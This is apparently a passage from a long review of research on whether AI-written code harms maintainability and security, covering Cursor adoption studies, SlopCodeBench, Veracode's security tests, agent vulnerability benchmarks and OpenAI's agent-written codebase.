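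The old fixes are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training and could reproduce a human solution from memory. That would make the agents look more like people than they are. The plan requires each fix to be valid code but not to pass the project's tests, so a short, tidy patch that doesn't solve the problem could score well.

The study also leaves out measures that mainly concern security. It could show whether agents add more code smells than people doing the same work, but not why the AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined introduced more security issues than they fixed.

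## Cursor in 806 projects: whether AI-written code slows later work

Duplicated code and lingering flaws harm a team most if they make its software harder to change. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that Sentry's chief technology officer and others think AI makes projects easier to start but produces bloated code that slows development in the long run.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this slowdown in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Output jumped for about two months and then fell back, but the code seems to have stayed more complex.

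### Before and after Cursor

Projects that use Cursor often store a file of instructions for the agent in the repository. To estimate when each project adopted Cursor, He and colleagues searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first one. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025. The median project had three contributors, which left many projects with few people to review code.

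A simple before-and-after comparison would count changes that were happening anyway as effects of Cursor. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in similar projects that didn't use Cursor. For example, if a project went from adding 1,000 lines a month to 1,500 after adopting Cursor, while similar projects without it went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect would be 500 minus 200, or 300 lines a month. He and colleagues chose comparison projects with the same main programming language and similar recent activity. They used months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, then compared the prediction with what happened.

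| Measure | Average change after adoption | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months, so the average for lines added understates the early peak. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The complexity score comes from SonarQube, a static analysis program, and rises with each branch or loop, especially when one is nested inside another.

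The method assumes that, without Cursor, adopters would have followed the same path as the comparison group. Two results support this assumption. The groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption, and the effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote most of the code. However, a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to start a large piece of work. Its output and the complexity of its code would then rise even without Cursor, and matching projects on past activity would not correct for this. Projects in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time, not the effect of AI as a whole.

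The finding that complexity rises also depends on the statistical technique. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences. Adopters added more lines in all three analyses, but one showed no significant change in complexity (−3.8%) or warnings (−10.5%). He and colleagues suggest that this version is less able to detect effects because it analyses each month's adopters separately, in small groups. Small groups can't fully explain the discrepancy, because this version's 95% range for complexity, roughly −23% to +20%, does not overlap with the range in the table. The main analysis also differs in adjusting for conditions after adoption, including the size of the codebase, which Cursor probably changes. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the short burst of output than for the lasting rise in complexity.

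The warnings are mostly about tidiness. In a partial sample with no comparison group, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month. Security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8, and warnings about outdated functions fell.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far to trust such warnings. The researchers had Cursor build ten complete applications, feature by feature, with a person guiding the work. The applications averaged 16,965 lines and scored 91% in manual checks of whether their features worked. SonarQube reported about 4,800 design issues. The researchers rejected 1,612 of them, a third, as false alarms, which left 3,193, or about 19 per thousand lines. A second tool, CodeScene, found 1,305 issues, of which only 133 overlapped with SonarQube's. Common problems included duplicated code, overlong functions and poor error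 handling. The study had no human-written versions of the same applications for comparison, so it can't show that Cursor's designs are worse than people's, but it does show that an application can mostly work and still contain hundreds of places a reviewer might want to change.

### Does complexity slow the next month's work?

He and colleagues used a second analysis to test whether messier code reduces later output. It relates the lines added in one month to the complexity of the code in the month before. A burst of new code also makes a project more complex, so the analysis predicts complexity from its values in earlier months, which this month's burst can't have affected.

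The paper reports that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added later by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings reduces them by 50.3%. The first figure does not match the paper's own coefficient for complexity, which is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale. With that coefficient, doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2 to the power of −0.718, or 0.61, a fall of about 39%. On the same basis, the 41.6% rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor would reduce the lines added by about 22%.

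A loss of that size would matter, but it could not have wiped out a three- to fivefold increase within two months. In an earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues calculated that complexity would have to rise 3.28-fold to cancel Cursor's boost, which they considered unlikely. Their second explanation, which they can't test with their data, is that developers may have been excited by the new tool at first, grown frustrated with its limits, and then used it less or given it up. If so, much of the drop in output is weak evidence about the state of the code.

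Lines added are also a poor measure of speed. A developer who spends a week simplifying a program may add almost none, while pasting in the same function five times raises the count. The number of commits, the other measure of output, barely changed after projects adopted Cursor.

The same analysis suggests that much of the added complexity came from the extra code, and that a team writing as much code by hand in the same time would have added most of that complexity too. After accounting for how quickly the codebases grew, He and colleagues attribute a 9.0% rise in complexity to Cursor itself.

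### One handover between developers

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of teams choosing when to adopt a tool. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran one in two phases with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without AI. If AI had made the code harder to work with, the new participants who received AI-assisted code should have taken longer or written worse code.

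They did neither to a significant degree. Borg and colleagues measured completion time, test coverage and CodeHealth, a CodeScene score that falls as a file accumulates code smells. Their analysis suggests that any advantage from AI was small at most and very uncertain. The only hint of an effect on quality was a slightly better CodeHealth score when the original developer used AI habitually. In the first phase, participants with AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, so they seem to have saved time without creating extra work for the next developer. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells code analysis and would presumably have gained more from a finding that AI damages code.

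The experiment took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents. Participants mainly used tools that complete lines or answer questions, and they had to fit the suggestions into a working program, which usually requires reading them. The result is therefore good evidence that AI assistance need not harm maintainability when a professional stays involved, but weak evidence about code that nobody has read. Borg and colleagues list code bloat and cognitive debt as risks that still need study.

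The experiment also covered only one handover. Suppose every unread change makes the next one take 2% longer. No experiment of this size would detect a 2% delay, but after thirty such changes, the next would take 81% longer than the first.

### Agents that extend their own programs

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, is designed to reveal this kind of accumulation. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version has to search only Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version will have to undo them twice.

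At each step, the agent gets the new requirements and its code from the previous step, but not its earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later steps. It never sees the tests, and no person reads or corrects its work.

Besides verbosity, Orlanski and colleagues measure what they call structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few tangled functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. The weight of each function is

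weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines, which weighs 120, and nine functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 120 / 300, or 40%. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to complexity 24 and 144 lines, that function weighs 288 and erosion reaches 62%. Putting the feature in new, small functions would have lowered it.

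Agents usually made the large functions larger. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of highly complex functions went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one helper for all of them. In *agent copy pasta*, a blog post about an earlier round of tests, Orlanski called agents "exceptionally lazy" about extending their programs because they did not refactor when they should have.

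Human code eroded too, but less often. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the 473 human repositories that Orlanski and colleagues examined. They also calculate that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' programs, but this comparison is shaky because the steps differ in size. Each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project covers the changes between two sampled commits, which may include very little new code.

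Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, publishes results for newer models. The "fully correct" column gives the share of steps at which a program passed every test, including tests from earlier steps.

| Code written by | Fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
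| GPT 6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newer models write much less padding, and GPT 6 Astra's code is slightly less verbose than the average human repository. Erosion has barely improved since GPT 5.5. The last three models in the table ran at a very high effort setting, which lets a model work longer on each step. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 cost roughly a quarter as much per step and GPT 6 Astra roughly a third as much, but both had an erosion of 0.70, the same as Opus 4.5. A team that lowers the effort setting to save money may therefore get more tangled code. These figures are averages over all steps, so they don't show whether the newer models' programs decay more slowly.

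Instructions can help at the start. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt listing wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and average erosion fell by 34% to 58%. In most cases the code still got worse from step to step, and the prompt lowered the share of fully correct steps by 2.4 percentage points on average.

### Untidy code or broken code

SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code gets messier and that agents do worse at later steps. The pass rate on tests of each step's main features falls from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. But this does not establish that messier code causes the failures, because the later steps may be harder. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would have to give some agents clean code for the same late step.

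Two other benchmarks come closer to that comparison. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of consecutive pull requests. An agent attempts the second task in two codebases, one where an agent did the first task and one where a human did. Agent-written code hindered agents more often than human-written code did, with gaps in success rates of up to 13.1%. The usual static measures of maintainability generally did not explain the gaps.

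*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. Its benchmark has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 real Python repositories. Agents did worse when they started from other agents' changes than from the developers' own code, mainly because the agents' changes had already broken something. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents succeeded 2.7 percentage points more often than when they started from the developers' code (95% range −0.5 to +6.1). Any disadvantage from untidy but working code was therefore probably no larger than half a percentage point.

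This is the best evidence against worrying about code smells when agents do the maintenance. It comes from short sequences in codebases that people designed, so it can't rule out problems that build up slowly over dozens of changes. It also covers only cases where the earlier changes worked, as judged by tests the agents couldn't see. A team whose own test suite misses the faults those tests catch would unknowingly pass broken code to the next agent.

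### Which result applies to code nobody reads

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they test different situations. Borg et al. tested one handover between professionals who understood their own code. He et al. followed real projects through many changes, with an unknown amount of review. In SlopCodeBench, an agent makes all the changes and no person looks at them.

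Better tools don't explain the differences well. The benchmark with the newest models shows some of the worst decay, although those models write cleaner code than their predecessors. He et al. also found broadly similar effects whether projects adopted Cursor before or after it gained agent features. Supervision and the number of changes seem more important, but no study has varied either one while keeping everything else the same.

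SlopCodeBench comes closest to a codebase that nobody reads. Its conditions are in some ways harsher than real ones, because most teams let agents run tests, many use AI review, and users complain when something breaks. In other ways they are less demanding, because the programs start empty and stop after at most eight steps, whereas a company may keep adding to the same unread code for years.

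## Security tests of AI-generated code

Code that is easy to change can still be insecure, and ordinary tests often miss security flaws because an insecure program may do everything its users want. Researchers therefore give AI models programming tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution, and count how often the models write the safe one. Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has repeated one such test since 2025. On average, models passed 55% of the tasks at first, 56% in July 2026 and 62% in October 2026.

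### How Veracode's test works

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each one, the model receives a single function with part of its code missing and a comment describing what that part should do. The prompt doesn't mention security. There are five tasks for each combination of language and flaw type, and four flaw types:

- **SQL injection:** text from a user becomes part of a database command.
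- **Cross-site scripting:** text from a user becomes part of a web page and runs as a program in other people's browsers.
- **Log injection:** text from a user creates false entries in a program's log.
- **Weak cryptography:** the program protects data with a method that attackers can break.

In one Python task, the model must fetch a user's record from a database, given an ID that somebody has typed in. It could do so in either of these ways:

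```python
# Unsafe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

Both versions work for an ordinary ID such as 42. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the unsafe version selects every row where `id = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is always true, so the program returns everyone's records. The safe version sends the command and the ID separately, so the database looks for a user whose ID is that exact string and finds none.

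Cross-site scripting is a similar mistake on a web page. If a site displays names exactly as people enter them, an attacker can register a name that contains a small program, which runs in the browser of anyone who views the page. Programmers prevent this by escaping the text, which means replacing characters such as `<` with harmless codes.

Veracode runs its own scanner on the completed functions that compile. The test doesn't check whether the code performs its intended task, so a model could pass by omitting the database query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found this was extremely rare.

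### Results from July 2025 to October 2026

| Round | Average pass rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | – |
| October 2025 | 57% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

The October 2025 average comes from the 20 individual scores Veracode listed. The July 2026 figures are from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The latest figures are from a press release in which Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since 2025.

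The top score rose from 72% to 73% in a year. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% the year before, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also gives 72% as that year's best, but the press release calls 73% a record that beat a previous high of 68%. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the two top scores differ by about one task if Veracode used the same set both years.

Veracode's averages depend on which models it includes. It gives 56% as the average for more than 100 models, but it also reports averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models, and the overall average should fall between those two. The 56% fits the 11 models that were new in July much better. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, behind GPT-5.5, and that six of the 11 scored 50% to 53%. The October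 average covers 18 models, so some of the rise to 62% may come from the different set of models.

Pass rates vary much more by type of flaw than by model. The July figures below are from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, and the October figures are from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

| Flaw type | First report, 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
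|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | – |

Vonk notes that nearly all of the October gain came from one type of flaw. That type must have been log injection, because the pass rates for the other three barely changed. If the four types count equally, the pass rate for log injection rose by about 20 points, to roughly a third.

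Veracode attributes the gap between flaw types to the code available to the model. The safe database query is correct wherever the ID came from, but escaping is correct only if the text came from an outsider and has not already been escaped elsewhere in the program. A single function may not be enough to check either condition. The 15% score is therefore harsh, since a careful programmer would look at the rest of the program before deciding whether to escape the text.

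The pass rate also varies by programming language. In July 2026, models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* gives 58% for C# and 57% for JavaScript. Veracode suspects that the Java rate is low because models have learned from a lot of old Java code written before programmers knew about flaws such as SQL injection. Model size made almost no difference, but models that reason before answering did slightly better than those that don't (56% against 51%).

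### What the pass rate leaves out

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. As The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out, the company sells tools to find and fix these flaws, and it released the July report a week before Black Hat, a major security conference. But Veracode has also reported an improvement, and it describes its method in enough detail for others to criticise.

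A more serious weakness is that no human programmers did the 80 tasks, so the 44% failure rate can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. The studies of public repositories discussed earlier had mixed results, ranging from somewhat more security warnings in agents' code to somewhat fewer risky patterns. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure, though those findings may have little bearing on current agents.

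The average pass rate also depends on which flaws Veracode chose to test. In July, it would have been about 85% with only the SQL injection and cryptography tasks, and about 14% with only the other two types. Neither mix is obviously closer to ordinary programming than Veracode's.

An attacker cannot exploit every flaw that a scanner reports. The unsafe query above is harmless if the program only fills in IDs that it generated itself. Scanners also miss flaws, sometimes most of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a test of code from GitHub Copilot in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of the samples, while people who inspected the code by hand found it in 74%. Veracode chose flaw types that its scanner detects accurately, so the error in its results is probably much smaller.

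### Why published rates vary so widely

The best-known early figure comes from a 2021 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, which found that about 40% of the programs Copilot generated were vulnerable. Its tasks and methods differ from those behind Veracode's 44% in July 2026, so the similar figures don't show a lack of progress over those five years. Other studies that Santos de Moura and colleagues review found flaws in at least 62% of C programs from nine models and at least 11% of PHP websites written by GPT-4.

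Part of the variation comes from what researchers count, since the same code can produce different results. Suppose an agent builds applications that each have 50 functions of 40 lines, and it makes a security mistake in 5% of the functions. Researchers who treat each function as a task and count per task would report a flaw rate of 5%. Those who count per line would report 1.25 flaws per thousand lines. Those who count applications with at least one flaw would report 92%, assuming that the mistakes are independent.

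Every Veracode task calls for a security decision, but most everyday software changes do not. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found new security issues in only 1.7% of AI-written commits.

### Tests that attack the code

A more direct method is to run the code and attack it. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models each generate 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks in five languages. They first tested whether each solution worked, then gave it an input designed to exploit the expected flaw.

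They found more progress than Veracode did. In all seven model families they followed, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first. About 30% of GPT-4o's solutions worked but were insecure, compared with about 10% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Veracode's best scores also jumped when GPT-5 appeared and improved little in the following year.

The two tests gave different results for cross-site scripting. OpenAI's flagship models cut their failures to zero in this study, although models failed 85% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks in July. Perhaps the descriptions in the newer study make it clearer that the text comes from outside. But some flaw types had only one or two tasks, and the models may have seen the tasks in training. Log injection remained a problem in nearly every model, even though removing line breaks from the text is enough to prevent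 it.

Models often used whatever method the language or the prompt made easiest. When they had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go solutions were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library does not run unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm. When the task involved YAML, a text format for structured data, Python solutions mostly used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported, and 80% were insecure. None of the JavaScript solutions were insecure, since the standard loader in that language is safe. Safer libraries may therefore protect unreviewed code, whichever model writes it.

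Writing a single function is still very different from building and testing whole programs, as an agent does. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project and gave the agent a description of what the replacement should do, without mentioning security. For each vulnerability, the agent must write a function in one task, one or more whole files in another, and a larger part of the project in the third. Hidden tests check that the code works and then run a real attack against it.

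The agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write a Java component that imports an archive of YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, and fixed a bug that its own tests uncovered. The component passed all 14 hidden tests of its features but failed all four security tests, because it used a loader that lets an uploaded file specify which objects the program creates.

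These scores don't measure how often agents write insecure code in everyday work. Human developers had written a vulnerable version in every original project, so the original human code would score zero on these tasks. The researchers also deliberately picked many of the hardest cases. Since most of the vulnerabilities are public, some models seem to have memorized the original code. Wu, Ge and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original program, including its flaw.

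The agents completed fewer of the larger tasks, but the share of solutions that both worked and were secure was at least as high for the largest tasks as for single functions. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote secure solutions for nearly a third of the largest tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the surrounding design that led to the original flaw, while an agent with more freedom chooses its own checks.

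### Asking for secure code

Four of the agents repeated all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four agents, a one-sentence reminder removed a good share of the flaws with no noticeable drop in how often the code worked. This suggests that these agents can often avoid a flaw but don't unless someone asks. The reminder helped most where a standard remedy exists, such as checking that a file path stays inside its folder. It did little where the agent had to decide which data to keep private or which network addresses to refuse, probably because the right choice depends on how people will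 use the program.

Even with the reminder, most of the code remained insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a different set of agent tasks. ("Vibe coding" means telling an AI model what a program should do without paying much attention to the code.) More than 70% of the working code had exploitable flaws, and the paper concluded that prompts alone were not an adequate fix.

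### Flaws that agents copy

Under the first section's model of accumulation, existing flaws could lead to new ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 20 pairs of tasks built from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe in one and mostly unsafe in the other.

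All five agents wrote less secure code in the unsafe version. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%, and the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. In one case, the agent read a similar file and included a data-size check only when that file had one. Asking for secure code or warning the agent not to copy bugs reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The effect was much weaker when the agent did not need the existing code. In a second experiment, agents built new web applications next to unrelated ones. Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of working and secure applications by an average of 3.4 points, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The 35-point drop is probably near the upper end of what a team would see, because the researchers chose places where closely similar code existed and edited that code to be mostly safe or unsafe.

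When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents found the flaw in 70% of cases. A separate check after the code is written might catch many copied flaws. But the test covered only code known to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms such a check would raise in sound code.

The same mechanism can also help a team, because fixing every copy of a flaw gives later agents safer examples to follow. If the team leaves the copies in place, the number of flaws per change may rise even as the models improve.

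### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

To measure flaws in released software rather than in benchmark output, researchers can start from CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 CVEs linked to AI-generated code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

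According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the project attributes a flaw by using the affected software's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines, then checking that commit for more than 15 signs of AI use. It starts from a published vulnerability. The signs are much like the labels Liu and colleagues searched for.

Like their study, this method misses unlabelled AI-written code. It also requires access to the project's history, which rules out most commercial software. The lab scanned 46,831 advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities), but only 24% came with a fix, and without one it is hard to tell which lines caused the vulnerability. Many flaws never become CVEs because the catalogue mainly covers software that people distribute, and a flaw in a company's own website usually doesn't qualify. For these reasons, the count of 78 is almost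 certainly far too low.

The count can also be too high, since people write some of the lines in commits labelled as AI-generated. CVE counts can also include invented vulnerabilities. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reports that AI had made up 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, yet they reached the US government's vulnerability database.

The steep rise in early 2026 could have happened without AI-written code getting worse, because more of it was in use, more of it carried labels, and more people were looking for flaws. Five of the ten most recent entries on the lab's page concerned one program, OpenClaw, which had attracted a lot of attention from security researchers. Vulnerabilities can be published only after someone finds them, so flaws in code that agents wrote in 2026 may keep surfacing for years.

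### Why a steady flaw rate can mean more flaws

If the flaw rate stays constant, the number of new flaws grows with the volume of code, as in the simple model of accumulation. The number can grow even when the rate falls. The failure rate in Veracode's tests fell from 44% in July to 38% in October, but at those rates, agents that doubled their work from 1,000 to 2,000 security-sensitive tasks a month would still increase their new flaws from 440 to 760 a month.

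A 16% increase in the amount of code would cancel that improvement. Projects that adopted Cursor added about 29% more lines on average in the study by He and colleagues. If security-sensitive work grew at the same rate, such a project would introduce about 11% more flaws than before, even with better models.

Veracode also warns that the same 44% failure rate now applies to half of all committed code. Much of that code replaces code that people would otherwise have written, which would also have contained flaws. Code that would not otherwise have been written adds flaws whether AI or a person writes it. The replacement code adds flaws overall only if AI fails more often than people do on the same tasks, and Veracode has not measured the human failure rate.

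All of these are flaws in the code as the model first wrote it. The Next Web notes that Veracode tested models without agents, safeguards or human review, so its figure does not measure how often flaws reach users. A team that stops reading its code gives up human review and relies on agents and safeguards to catch the model's mistakes.

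## Two teams that stopped requiring human review

A team that merges code without reading it needs another way to catch its agents' mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI and StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can use which systems, each published an account of a team that works this way. Engineers on the OpenAI team may review code but don't have to, while StrongDM's AI team forbids review. OpenAI's account is mostly about keeping the code orderly, and StrongDM's is mostly about testing what the software does. Both companies were describing their own work, so the accounts are better evidence of what the teams tried than of how well it worked.

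### A million lines in five months

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write every line. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

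The product is a desktop app in which an AI agent does office work such as data analysis, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used it by February. In the interview *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Lopopolo says about 250,000 of the million lines are Markdown, a text format that the team uses for documentation and instructions to agents. The other 750,000 or so lines average at least 500 per pull request.

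An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews its own work and asks other agents to review it too. It revises the change until they approve it, and often merges the pull request itself. At first, this loop did not always end. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo recalls that the agent writing the code accepted every comment from the agent reviewing it. The team told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to raise only the more serious problems. It also let the writing agents postpone or reject comments. That got changes merged, but a more lenient reviewer probably lets more flaws through, and Lopopolo gives no figures for either version of the loop.

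### How weak patterns spread

Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. For example, the code for one screen might guess at the format of the data it receives instead of checking it. An agent building a second screen reads the first to see how the project does things, and makes the same guess. By the tenth screen, guessing looks like the project's standard method, and a change in the data format may break all ten. Sun and colleagues measured the same tendency in their experiments with security flaws.

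Some of the bad code came from missing guidance. The team's designer wanted to test a screen for scheduling tasks and had Codex build the whole feature, including the code behind the screen. The engineers had not yet written down how such code should fit into the app, and Codex put part of the scheduler in the user interface code. Lopopolo called the result a "spaghetti mess", and the team removed it. After that, the designer built only the screens for a new feature, which was enough to find out whether people wanted it.

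For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This stopped working as the agents produced more code. In the first section's model of accumulation, the number of new flaws grows with the number of changes, and the engineers still had only one day a week to fix them.

### What replaced the Fridays

The team began by writing its preferences into the repository as "golden principles". One is that agents should use shared packages instead of writing their own small helper functions, which targets the duplication that GitClear and others measured. Another is that agents should check the format of incoming data instead of guessing it.

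Agents don't reliably follow written advice, so the team also turned rules into automatic checks. Each area of the app, such as its settings, has six layers, from data definitions to the user interface. One layer can depend on another only in a permitted direction, so if the user interface uses the business logic, the business logic can't use the user interface. Codex wrote custom linters, static analysis tools that enforce a project's own rules, to reject any change that breaks the layering. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming rules. Their error messages include instructions the agent can use to fix the problem.

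Finally, the team scheduled agents to search the codebase for departures from the principles, grade each area and open pull requests with small repairs. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, which counts as skimming by the standard in the first section.

In the model, the linters lower the number of flaws per change, and the clean-up agents raise the share of old flaws that the team removes each month. The clean-up agents alone could offset the extra changes. In the original example, tripling the number of changes raised the stock of flaws from 2,000 to 6,000. If clean-up agents also tripled the monthly removal rate, from 5% to 15%, the stock would stay at 2,000.

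Lopopolo gives an example of turning a failure into a rule. If the app breaks because a network request has no time limit, an engineer asks Codex to add one and to update the documentation to require a time limit on every network request. Liu and colleagues found a long-lived request with this flaw in another project, and such a rule could have led a clean-up agent to it.

However, the rules cover only problems that somebody has noticed and can describe, and a mistaken rule spreads through the codebase as efficiently as a good one. One of the Latent Space hosts worried about this because the person who writes a permanent rule may not think of the exceptions. Lopopolo replied that the team's prompts let agents push back.

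### Is the evidence any good?

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded to OpenAI's post six days later in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She found the approach promising but incomplete, because all the measures aim at maintainability and she saw no "verification of functionality and behaviour". Without such verification, a codebase can obey every rule about layers and file sizes and still calculate the wrong total.

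This criticism is a little too strong. Lopopolo's post describes agents that start the app, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video of the app working. But these checks cover only the change being made, and the agent that made the change runs them. The post gives the number of lines and pull requests but not the number of bugs, outages or security flaws, so a reader can't tell whether the checks are sufficient.

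Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has "a vested interest in us believing in AI-maintainable code", since it sells the agent that wrote this code. The team spent five months building its rules around a new codebase, and Böckeler doubts that adding such rules to an old, irregular one would always be worth the effort. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other repositories will get the same results without similar investment.

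The largest unknown, as OpenAI acknowledges in its post, is how well the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will remain coherent over years. The first commit was only about fifteen months ago, so nobody could know yet. SlopCodeBench gives some reason for concern, because agents' programs grew more tangled over at most eight steps. But those agents had no linters, clean-up agents or engineers adding rules, so the benchmark doesn't test OpenAI's method.

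### OpenAI's product since February 2026

By April, most human review took place after the merge. Lopopolo told Latent Space about reading a sample of the merged code to see where the agents were struggling, much as the head of a 500-person department might. People still decided when to prepare a release and had to approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main features work, before the app went out to users. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of Lopopolo's account, adds that before merging, people reviewed complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between parts of the program.

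The engineers found it hard to keep up with their own codebase. Lopopolo admitted to having "lost track very often" of the state of the code. Once, a teammate switched the agents to a different program for operating the app, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. That change was an improvement, but a harmful one could have gone unnoticed too. The engineers met for 45 minutes every day to share what they knew. For seven people, that comes to about 26 hours a week, roughly two-thirds of one engineer's time. Counts of merged pull requests leave out this time spent dealing with comprehension debt.

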